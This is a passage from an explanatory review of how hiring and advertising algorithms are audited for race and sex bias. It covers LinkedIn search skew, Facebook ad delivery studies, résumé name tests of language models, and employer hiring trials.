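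LinkedIn measured success by "skew", the natural logarithm of a group's share of the top *k* places divided by its share of the candidate set. If women are 40 percent of the candidate set but hold 8 of the top 25 places (32 percent), their skew is ln(0.32/0.40) = −0.22. LinkedIn reported that, in the top 100, the average skew of the worse-off group in each search improved from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the group's share of places rose from about 77 to 99 percent of its share of the candidate set.

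Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite, a $170-a-month version of the tool, to collect about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches in New York. They inferred sex mainly from first names, and their labels matched a manual check of 5,700 profiles 95 percent of the time. In nearly every search with a complete enough candidate list, women were under-represented in the first 25 places. The gap mostly disappeared by rank 100, but many recruiters may not read that far.

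For a stricter test, Behzad and colleagues used the 12 searches in which they could see over 99 percent of the candidates. The average skew of the worse-off sex was significantly below −0.011 after each of the first four pages. Some skew is unavoidable, since the first place must go to either a man or a woman, but women were still underrepresented at the very top after the researchers subtracted the smallest possible skew.

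In searches repeated on five consecutive days, women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men, by about 7 percentage points. Some people may have disappeared from the results because they found jobs, which an outsider can't check.

The audit is good evidence that these searches didn't meet the published standard, but it doesn't show why. LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019, or its records of members' sex may differ from the labels based on names. Recruiter Lite also shows only people within three steps of the user's network, a group the researchers estimated at about 4.5 million. The standard covers only the retrieved candidates, so it doesn't count qualified women whom retrieval missed.

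### Who sees a job advertisement

When an employer advertises on a social network, it chooses the wording, picture, budget and target audience. The platform then decides which members of that audience see the advertisement by holding an auction each time it has space to fill. On Facebook, the winner depended on the bid, the predicted response and the advertisement's estimated quality and relevance. If an advertisement for lumberjacks reaches mostly men, the cause could be the employer's targeting, competition from other advertisers, a difference in qualifications or the platform's predictions.

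For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to separate some of these causes. They first ruled out targeting as a cause by giving the advertisements they compared the same or equivalent audiences, without selecting for sex or race.

Competition between advertisers affected who saw the advertisements. An earlier study by Lambrecht and Tucker found that advertisements for careers in science and technology reached more men, although women were more likely to click on them, possibly because other advertisers paid more to reach women. To test this, Ali and colleagues ran identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience went from over 55 percent male at very low budgets to under 45 percent male at high ones. In later tests they ran the advertisements at the same time and with the same budget,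 so that all faced the same competition.

The content of the advertisement made a much larger difference. One about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75 percent male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience more than 90 percent female. The picture had the largest effect. When Ali and colleagues swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although men and women each clicked as often as before.

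To test whether Facebook was predicting people's interest from an ad's picture without waiting for their reactions, researchers made pictures 98 percent transparent. Users saw a white square, but software could still read the image. When the target audience was all American adults, the invisible versions of stereotypically masculine pictures reached audiences that were about 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for the stereotypically feminine ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so automated predictions must have caused the difference.

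The team then advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each. The audience for lumber jobs was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for jobs at taxi companies was 75 percent black. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers had uploaded a list of North Carolina voters that contained only white people from some regions and only black people from others. The region where someone saw the advertisement indicated that person's race. About a tenth of the views came from outside these regions, so the researchers could not classify them.

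### Separating qualifications from predictions

Facebook could have replied that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks, and American law allows employers to advertise according to genuine job qualifications. Imana and colleagues addressed this objection by comparing two advertisements for the same kind of job at companies with different proportions of women. Someone qualified to deliver pizza for Domino's should also be qualified to deliver groceries for Instacart, where a higher proportion of the workers are women. Both advertisements should therefore reach the same proportion of women if the platform's ad delivery depends only on qualifications, but the Instacart advertisement should reach a higher proportion if delivery reproduces each company's existing workforce.

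The researchers ran three trials for each pair of companies on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. The table shows how many trials had a statistically significant difference between the two audiences.

| Job | Company or industry with fewer women | Company or industry with more women | Facebook | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
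| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 18% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewellery shops | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the audiences differed in the same direction as the workforces. The one significant result on LinkedIn barely passed the threshold. With nine tests at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 37 percent chance of at least one significant result even if no real difference exists.

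The method doesn't require knowing how many women are online. If 55 percent of the qualified people using the platform that day are women, both advertisements should reach about 55 percent women. Other advertisers' bids and the time of day also affect both equally. Any difference in the share of women reached therefore comes from how the platform treats the two advertisements.

The finding for LinkedIn is less certain than the one for Facebook because the samples were smaller. In one trial, women made up 49.2 percent of the people of known sex who saw the Domino's advertisement (233 of 474) and 54.5 percent of those who saw Instacart's (232 of 426). This difference of 5.3 points is in the expected direction, but chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 6.5 points in samples of this size. LinkedIn may therefore have had a modest skew that the audit couldn't detect.

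Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's choice of objective affects the skew. They had first asked the platforms to find people likely to respond, as most employers would. When they instead asked Facebook to show the advertisements to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but were still significant in at least two of the three trials for each job. The employer's choice of objective may therefore increase the skew, but it can't explain all of it.

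The paired advertisements rule out differences in qualifications more convincingly than differences in preferences. Women may be more likely to click on an advertisement from Instacart, and Facebook may predict this correctly. Even so, a qualified woman who would have liked the Domino's job is less likely to hear about it. Facebook had by then agreed, in a legal settlement, to stop employers from targeting job advertisements by age, sex or postcode, but it still selected who in the permitted audience saw them.

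### Finding the cause from outside

The advertising studies could trace the cause further than most audits because the researchers supplied the advertisements. *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* used a similar approach on four Chinese job boards, with fictitious applicants who differed only in sex. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 percent less and required 0.9 percent less experience. The wording differed much more, with jobs recommended only to the woman in a pair containing 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female language than those recommended only to the man.

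The study concluded that these gaps came mainly from software that used the applicant's declared sex as a direct input. Few outside audits can identify the responsible feature so clearly. For real applicants, removing declared sex would still leave other features that act as proxies for it.

An auditor who only types queries has much less control. Suppose a search for "engineer" returns mostly pictures of men. The index might contain few pictures of female engineers. The features might be responsible, for example if captions call men "engineers" and women "female engineers", so that the men's captions match the query more closely. The labels might also be responsible. Kay and colleagues found that people rated image results more highly when they matched stereotypes, so a system trained on ratings or clicks could learn to rank such pictures higher. The engine might also be tailoring results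 to the searcher's history or location. Auditors can reduce this last effect by using new accounts and clearing the browser's history, but the other three causes can still produce the same page.

AI-written answers, which search engines now often place above the ordinary results, are even harder to audit. They have no ranked positions to count, and their wording can change when someone repeats the query. An auditor would have to ask each question many times and record which people or sources the answers mention. If the answers mentioned mostly men, the cause might be the pages the engine retrieved or the language model that summarised them.

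Platforms could make audits more precise by releasing more data. LinkedIn hides the location of viewers in counties where two or fewer people saw an advertisement. In one set of trials, this prevented Imana and colleagues from inferring the sex of 31 to 44 percent of the viewers. They recommended that platforms report more about who sees each advertisement, using methods that protect privacy. Auditors could then measure the gaps more accurately, but to find the causes they would usually still need the kind of inside access that the researchers who studied the health-risk score had.

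## Résumé tests of language models

An outside auditor can write an application, change the name on it and send out both versions, but can't edit the people in a recruiter's database. Economists have tested employers this way for decades, and researchers now test language models the same way. These tests measure the correspondence gap defined earlier, the average difference between the responses to the two versions.

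### The human baseline

Many of these tests derive from an experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, each with a name common among either white or black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that employers called back about 6.5 percent of the applicants with black-coded names and 9.7 percent of those with white-coded names.

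Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent over 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, choosing up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one white-coded name and one black-coded name. They used 76 first names because it is hard to separate the effect of race from the effect of particular names when there are only a few. Schools, work histories, ages and other details varied at random, so they didn't favour either race on average. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white-coded applicants and 23.0 percent of the black-coded ones.

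Later papers quote this gap as either 2.1 or 1.6 percentage points. The original abstract and main analysis give 2.1. Gao and colleagues give 1.6 and describe it as the gap after adjustment for employer and occupation, but in Kline and colleagues' own analysis by company and job title, the average gap is 2.0. The lower figure could come from either of two numbers in the original that are close to 1.6. The first is the gap for a reference applicant, a man under 40 who lists no clubs, pronouns or associate degree, and the second, in the appendix, is the average of a smooth curve fitted to the companies' individual gaps. Neither is the average over all applications, so 2.1 is the better baseline.

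Companies varied widely around this average. The 20 percent of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that black-coded applicants lost. Overall contact rates for men and women were nearly identical, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

The baseline may reflect automated screening as well as human decisions, because the applications went through the companies' hiring websites, and 83 of the 108 companies used an outside provider's system. The racial gap differed only modestly between providers. Kline and colleagues write that the choice of provider explains 0.1 percent of the variation between companies, but this appears to be a misplaced decimal point. Their tables give standard deviations of 0.0059 for providers and 0.0185 for companies, and the ratio of their squares is about 10 percent.

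### How similarity becomes a ranking

A program can use a language model's embeddings to sort résumés by their cosine similarity to the job description, without the model generating any text. A recruiter then reads the top of the list.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models as résumé screeners, using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. At the top of each résumé they put one of 120 first names and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among black and white Americans. Résumés from the same occupation as a job description were more similar to it than other résumés were, but only by 0.0437 on average.

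When similarities are this close together, a name's tiny effect can change who is shortlisted. Suppose 100 résumés have similarities spaced 0.0004 apart, and a name lowers one applicant's similarity by 0.002. The applicant drops five places, so someone in eighth place would fall to thirteenth and miss a shortlist of ten.

In more than three million comparisons of résumés with job descriptions, the models favoured white-associated names in 85.1 percent of tests and female-associated names in 11.1 percent. Names associated with Black men did worst, and in some sets of tests the models favoured another group's names every time.

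White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the statistical tests, but this figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was. With 10,000 shortlisted résumés, for example, a split of 51 to 49 percent would count as significant. Some names appear much more often than others in the models' training text, and Wilson and Caliskan found that changing how names were matched by frequency could change which race the models favoured in most tests. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2 percent.

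These were among the best open embedding models in April 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But in any system that ranks by embeddings, a small change in similarity can make an item lose its place.

### Fourteen models and a one-word answer

Gao and colleagues asked chat models to make hiring decisions. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was white-coded or black-coded. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second test compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs per model.

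Eight developers released the 14 models between May 2023 and April 2026. In the table, positive gaps favour white-coded or male names and negative gaps favour black-coded or female names. An asterisk marks a gap that chance could easily explain.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus black, in points | Pairs with two different answers | Male minus female, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
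| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | 7.4% | +0.11* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16* | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
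| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-coded and male names. Its answer was yes for only the white-coded applicant in 953 pairs and for only the black-coded applicant in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12 percent of all pairs. Every later model either showed no clear racial gap or favoured black-coded names, and ten of the twelve later models with results for sex favoured women. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini's and Grok's for race and Gemma's for sex) are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

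Most of the gaps are small. Only Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women would call for a closer look under the four-fifths rule. The model accepted about 22 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.79.

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is larger than the human one, as Gao and colleagues describe it, only if the human gap is taken to be 1.6 percentage points. If it is 2.1 points, the two gaps are practically equal. Even equal gaps would differ in practical meaning, because the model's answer was yes for 91 percent of applicants, while employers contacted only 24 percent. White-coded applicants were therefore 9 percent more likely to be contacted by employers but only 2 percent more likely to get a yes from the model. The comparison reverses for rejections. The model rejected about 10 percent of black-coded applicants and 8 percent of white-coded ones, a rate about a quarter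 higher for black-coded applicants, whereas employers failed to contact black-coded applicants only 3 percent more often.

A name can also affect individual answers when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers for the two applicants in 7.4 percent of pairs, a larger share than GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences went in both directions about equally often. These differences may have nothing to do with race. A model might respond to the spelling or rarity of a name, or its answers might vary slightly from one run to the next. The experiment had no pairs with two white-coded names, which would have shown how often answers differ for such reasons.

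The prompt gave the company, job title, location and date of the posting, but no description of the work. Gao and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning, so the result may not hold with reasoning switched on. GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13 percent of applicants in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, although the same procedure produced the profiles for both tests.

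### Salaries for men and women

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for men in a different task. They wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a line about memberships and languages, and some descriptive wording. For example, one version introduced "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" as an understanding people manager, and another introduced "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" as a technical lead.

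Five models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and one each from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families, estimated a salary for each résumé version. Each did so in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The average was also higher for the male versions within each of the six racial and ethnic groups.

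The male and female versions described the applicant in different words, so this gap reflects the models' responses to both the applicant's apparent sex and the wording. To separate the two, Keita and colleagues combined the male name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and vice versa. They used 300 résumés and four models, leaving out GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had retired it. The table shows how much each male element raised the estimated salary. An asterisk again marks a difference that chance could explain.

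| Model | Male name line, ordinary recruiter | Male wording, ordinary recruiter | Male name line, senior expert | Male wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

The male wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the male name line clearly did so in only four. In those four, the name line accounted for between a third and three fifths of the total gap.

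The effect of the wording is harder to interpret as bias. Some phrases in the male versions, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", suggest more responsibility, and a recruiter might reasonably expect that to mean higher pay. If men and women with the same experience describe themselves differently, a model that rewards one style will still produce a pay gap, as the employment-gap penalty did in the earlier example. But the phrases in the study were assigned by stereotype, so the results can't show how large the effect would be with real applicants' own words.

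The racial results were much less consistent. Keita and colleagues asked four models which group each version was meant to represent. The models were almost always right for the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions, but they identified only 48 percent of the Native American versions and 8 percent of the white ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A salary difference between a black and a white version may therefore come from comparing a clear signal of race with hardly any signal.

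The study also shows that random variation can be mistaken for discrimination unless a test measures how much answers to the same prompt differ. The models recommended jobs for each applicant, and the lists for matched men and women had few job titles in common. But in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two answers to the same prompt overlapped just as little.

### Testing the test

A model can pass a correspondence test without assessing applicants. If it accepts everyone, or only counts keywords, changing the name will make no difference. Researchers can rule this out with a positive control, a change that ought to affect the result. For example, they can remove five years of relevant experience from a résumé and check that its score falls.

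*Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 audit, tested three models that were current at the time, including one with openly available weights. As a control, it first confirmed that the models responded to real differences in quality. It then tried to provoke bias by using weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and vaguer job criteria with phrases about cultural fit. Racial and gender bias remained very small throughout.

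The audit also found a preference for applicants who seemed more experienced, but most of it was an artefact of how the résumés were built. A modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. The open-weight model also responded to a few explicit signals of minority status. The results for race and sex are reassuring, and more convincing than a single test that found no gap, but three models are too few to show how newer models generally behave.

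Wilson and Caliskan's comparison of occupations is also a positive control, but a weak one, because telling an accountant from a teacher is much easier than telling a good accountant from a mediocre one. Gao and colleagues report no check of this kind. Their models' acceptance rates for similar applicants ranged from 13 to 91 percent, so it would be useful to know which models responded to qualifications.

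### Why the results conflict

GPT-4o-mini's results in two of these studies mostly agree when the gender cue is the same. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, and the model gave women 1.85 percentage points more callbacks. In Keita and colleagues' test, it gave male versions salaries about 1 percent higher, but that advantage came from the wording. When they changed only the name line, the model gave men slightly lower salaries, by an amount that chance could explain.

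Cues other than names can produce effects that names don't. Keita and colleagues cite work by Glazko and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when disability-related awards were added, and by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. A model could therefore treat the names Emily and Lakisha alike and still penalise other signs of group membership.

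Researchers can also miss an effect by averaging over groups. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and Keita and colleagues report that the model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to black men. If a model lowered black men's scores by 2 points and raised black women's by 2 points, the average racial gap would be zero. Gao and colleagues' tables show race and sex separately, so they could hide a pattern like this.

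DeepSeek's results are harder to explain than GPT-4o-mini's. It favoured women by 2.12 points in callbacks, but its salary estimate for the ordinary recruiter rose by 1.47 percent when only the name line was changed to male. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and they also set it different tasks. A salary estimate can be read as a prediction of what the market pays, and men earn more on average, whereas choosing whom to interview is a decision. Age can't explain the salary gap because the matched versions stated the same age range, although GPT-4o-mini has been shown to invent younger women when it writes résumés.

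Even when a model has a single consistent preference, the form of its answer affects how large that preference looks. For example, a model might rate an applicant 72.4 out of 100 with a woman's name and 72.0 with a man's.

- If researchers ask for a score, the gap is 0.4 points.
- If they ask for a yes or no and the model says yes above 70, both versions pass and there is no gap.
- If the threshold is 72.2, only the woman passes.
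- If the model has to choose between the two versions, the woman wins every time.

A forced choice is the most sensitive test, but it can make a slight preference look like total exclusion. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses both scores and rankings, while *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) has models choose between two candidates. Results from such different tests can't be compared by their percentages alone.

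The wording of the prompt affects the results of some tests but not others. Keita and colleagues cite a study of hiring emails in which acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates. In their own experiment, telling the model to base the salary on the name alone widened the gap between men and women in eight of the ten combinations, even though the model still received the whole résumé. The role assigned to the model had no consistent effect. Assigning it the role of a senior expert with fairness training significantly narrowed the gap in seven of fifteen comparisons and widened it in two.

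Gaebler and colleagues, by contrast, found stable results when they had models assess applicants for teaching jobs. According to Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the racial and gender differences were often only a few percentage points. The differences persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts or changed the school district from a diverse one to a mostly white one. Wharton takes this as a sign that they come from the models' training. That is plausible for these applications, but the researchers tried only a few variations, and another prompt might still change the results.

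In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details of the kind employers use can also bring out a gap that doesn't appear with a bare prompt.

### Did later training reverse an older bias?

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour in post-training, partly to make it avoid discriminatory answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that models learn the familiar preference for white applicants from pretraining text, that post-training overcorrected and made them favour black applicants and women, and that newer methods are bringing the gaps back towards zero. OpenAI's models fit this account, with racial gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026.

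Wilson and Caliskan's results offer weak support for the idea that pretraining carries the older bias. Their embedding models were built on a model trained only to predict text, then trained further, mostly to match and sort documents. If pretraining carries the bias, one would expect to find it in these models. The support is weak because the direction of the models' racial preference depended on how the researchers matched the names.

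The main gap in the evidence is that the comparison includes only one older chat model, GPT-3.5-turbo. That model had also been through post-training, so its results can't isolate the effects of pretraining. Another 2023 study, by Veldanda and colleagues, found no detectable racial or gender bias in a small number of models. Gao and colleagues object that the résumés in that study differed in more than the name, which could have hidden an effect. Even so, the study's findings make it risky to treat one model as typical of its generation.

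Gao and colleagues also argue that a single mechanism probably shifted both the racial and gender preferences, because models that favour black-coded names tend to favour women too. This pattern depends almost entirely on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.31, but it falls to about −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. Among the later models, the one that most favoured women had no clear racial gap, and the one that most favoured black-coded names had only a modest preference for women.

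Researchers could test the effect of post-training directly with an open-weight model whose developer has published versions from before and after it. They could give both versions the same pairs of résumés and compare the probability of "yes" as the next word. If only the earlier version favoured white-coded names, post-training would be the likely cause. Comparing models from different years can't establish this, because developers also changed the pretraining text, model size and much else. The change in direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models is well supported, but post-training is still only a hypothesis for why it happened.

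### From the test to the workplace

The newest models Gao and colleagues compared date from spring 2026, and several are small, cheap versions of their developers' products. Keita and colleagues tested mostly older models. The direction of the gap has already changed once, so neither study is a reliable guide to models released since.

The applicants are also invented. Random combinations of schools and jobs can produce careers that no real person would have, and identical résumés leave out the differences that discrimination causes earlier in life. Names are imperfect signals of race because they can also suggest social class or nationality. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates among first names of the same race and sex, which suggests that class mattered little to those employers. A language model may respond differently.

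Employers rarely use a language model on its own with a two-sentence prompt. A commercial product may hide names, filter applicants by fixed rules, add the employer's own criteria or combine the model's score with others. Any of these could remove a gap between groups or create one. A small preference in the model's scores may have no effect if a recruiter reads every application, but it may determine who gets an interview if the recruiter reads only the first ten.

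Widespread use of one model could also concentrate the effect on the same applicants. The employers Kline and colleagues studied differed greatly in how much an applicant's name affected their response, so someone passed over by one company because of a name might do better at the next. If many companies bought screening software built on the same model, with similar prompts, that applicant could meet the same preference at all of them. Résumé tests can measure the preference in a model, but counting the people it kept from an interview would require the companies' records.

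## Evidence from employers, mandated audits and lawsuits

A few employers have given economists their hiring records or let them run experiments on real applications. These studies can compare an algorithm with the recruiters it would replace, which name tests of language models can't do. The comparison matters because a biased algorithm may still be an improvement if the recruiters are more biased.

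### A trial at a technology company

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a trial at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer. The algorithm gave about 800 of about 40,000 new applicants at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. A random half of these automatically got an interview, while the company's screeners decided as usual whether to interview the other half. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the trial.

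The most informative applicants are those whom the algorithm chose and the screeners would have rejected. Comparing the two halves shows how these applicants did as a group. Suppose each half had 400 applicants. The screeners interviewed about 50 percent of their half, or 200 people. In the half with automatic interviews, about 80 percent, or 320 people, were interviewed, and most of the rest withdrew. If that half received 44 more offers, then about 37 percent of the 120 extra interviews led to offers, which is the rate Cowgill reports.

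These applicants were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners had chosen. Those who joined the company also wrote and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more code. Lines of code are a crude measure of productivity, although colleagues reviewed every contribution.

Cowgill writes that the gains came from unconventional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less famous universities and people without a referral. But the draft is unfinished and the section for results by group is blank, so the trial is better evidence about the quality of the people hired than about race or sex.

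An algorithm trained on biased decisions can improve on them if the recruiters were inconsistent. Suppose a recruiter chooses 100 times between interviewing a graduate of a famous university and a graduate of an unknown one. The famous university's graduates pass 20 percent of their interviews and the others pass 40 percent. If the recruiter picks the unknown university only 10 times, the famous university's graduates will get 18 offers and the others will get 4. An algorithm trained on these results to predict offers for all applicants will favour the famous university. If the recruiter picks the unknown university 40 times, the famous university's graduates will get 12 offers and the others will get 16, so the algorithm will favour the unknown university.

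Screeners' inconsistency can have arbitrary causes. Cowgill cites research on how the weather and sports results affect people's decisions. But if interviewers are also prejudiced, their bias can be too strong for any amount of inconsistency among screeners to correct.

The trial also shows why publishing an algorithm's weights can mislead. Suppose an algorithm subtracts 5 points for a lack of experience, while the screeners in effect subtracted 10. Anyone reading the code would see a penalty, but inexperienced applicants would be better off with the algorithm.

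### Applicants the company never interviewed

The algorithm in the university example counted everyone without an offer as a failure, including people the recruiter had never interviewed, although nobody knows how those people would have done. This is called the selective-labels problem. An employer sees job performance only for the people it hires, and interview results only for the people it interviews.

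Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied the problem with records from a Fortune 500 company hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Of 88,666 applications, 4,892 led to an interview, so the company had no interview results for the other 94 percent.

Some developers avoid the gap by training a model to predict the recruiters' decisions, or by labelling everyone who wasn't interviewed as unsuitable. Both methods treat the recruiters' opinion of an applicant as a measure of the applicant's ability. Li and colleagues instead trained an ordinary model only on people who had been interviewed, and labelled each person by whether the company hired them.

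Such a model can still get stuck. If the company has interviewed few theatre graduates and those few did badly, the model will stop recommending theatre graduates, and the company will never find out whether they were typical. Li and colleagues therefore built a second model that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + α × uncertainty

Here α sets the size of the bonus. The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features differ from those of the people already in the training data.

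A simplified example with two groups shows how the bonus works. Suppose the company has interviewed 1,000 economics graduates and hired 12 percent of them, and has interviewed 25 theatre graduates and hired 8 percent. With α = 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95 percent confidence interval, the economists score 12 + 2 = 14 and the theatre graduates score 8 + 10.6 = 18.6, so the model recommends more theatre graduates. If the company has interviewed 400 theatre graduates and still hires 8 percent, their score falls to 10.7 and the model ranks economists higher again. If the low early hiring rate was bad luck, the additional interviews would show that too.

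Li and colleagues applied both models to applications from January 2018 to April 2019 and had each model select as many applicants for interviews as the recruiters had.

| Selected by | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all applicants) | 13.3% | 34% | Unknown |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

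Both models appeared to choose better candidates than the recruiters did. The ordinary model cut the share of black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the model with the bonus more than doubled it. A version of the bonus model that didn't use race, ethnicity or sex still selected more black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

The models' hiring rates are estimates because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues filled in the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar records. This would exaggerate the models' success if screeners had noticed weaknesses that weren't in the data. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned applications to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If screeners were good at spotting hidden weaknesses, the strict ones should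 have chosen better candidates, but they didn't.

This evidence is weaker than a live trial. The bonus model could learn only from people whom recruiters had also chosen to interview, which limited its exploration. Its label was the company's hiring decision, which could reflect interviewers' prejudices. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the increase in black and Hispanic interviewees would last only if enough of them did well.

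### AI scores and the people who see them

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested a commercial AI tool while recruiting a web developer. They told a random selection of 726 applicants that AI would assess their written interview answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would. About 69 percent of women finished the application when they expected AI, compared with 52 percent when they expected people. Among men, about 48 percent finished when they expected AI, compared with 60 percent when they expected people. In a separate survey, women expected more bias from human assessors than from AI, which may explain why more of them finished when they expected AI.

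In the second part of the study, 507 people who worked in technology each rated four of the applicants out of 100. When they saw first names but no AI scores, they gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names. It also shrank to about 1 point when evaluators saw both the names and the AI's scores, which were slightly higher for women than for men.

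Chance could explain the difference between the average gap with AI scores and the average gap without them. The evidence of an effect is stronger for the highest ratings, which matter most for getting an interview. Avery and colleagues also estimated that a tool would have to be substantially biased against women to leave fewer of them among the top applicants than there were without AI, assuming that applicants and evaluators behaved as they had in the experiments.

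A larger experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring* by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), compared AI with professional recruiters. Four recruiters and a widely used commercial tool independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs. Men were 59 percent of the applicants with scores, 63 percent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48 percent of the AI's. Applicants from under-represented racial groups, mostly black and Hispanic people, made up about 30 percent of the recruiters' top quarter and 37 percent of the AI's.

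These shares don't show which assessor was fairer. The recruiters' shortlist was closer to the mix of applicants, so the AI could have been underrating men. The researchers therefore checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles about a year later. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. Once the AI's scores were known, the recruiters' scores added almost no predictive information.

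This result calls for caution because other employers made those later hiring decisions, and some may have used the same tool. More than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 were customers of the tool's provider. The AI also read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the applicants, so part of the difference may come from hiding applicants' faces and voices, which an employer could do without AI.

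The same experiment found that many applicants dropped out when asked for a recorded interview, an effect that doesn't show up when comparing scores. When the next step was only to confirm their interest, 85 percent of applicants continued, compared with 68 percent for a live online interview and 40 percent for a recorded one. Men were 5 percentage points more likely than women to complete the recorded interview, so a tool that rates women highly can still lose a larger share of women than men before scoring them.

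### How strong is the case for algorithms?

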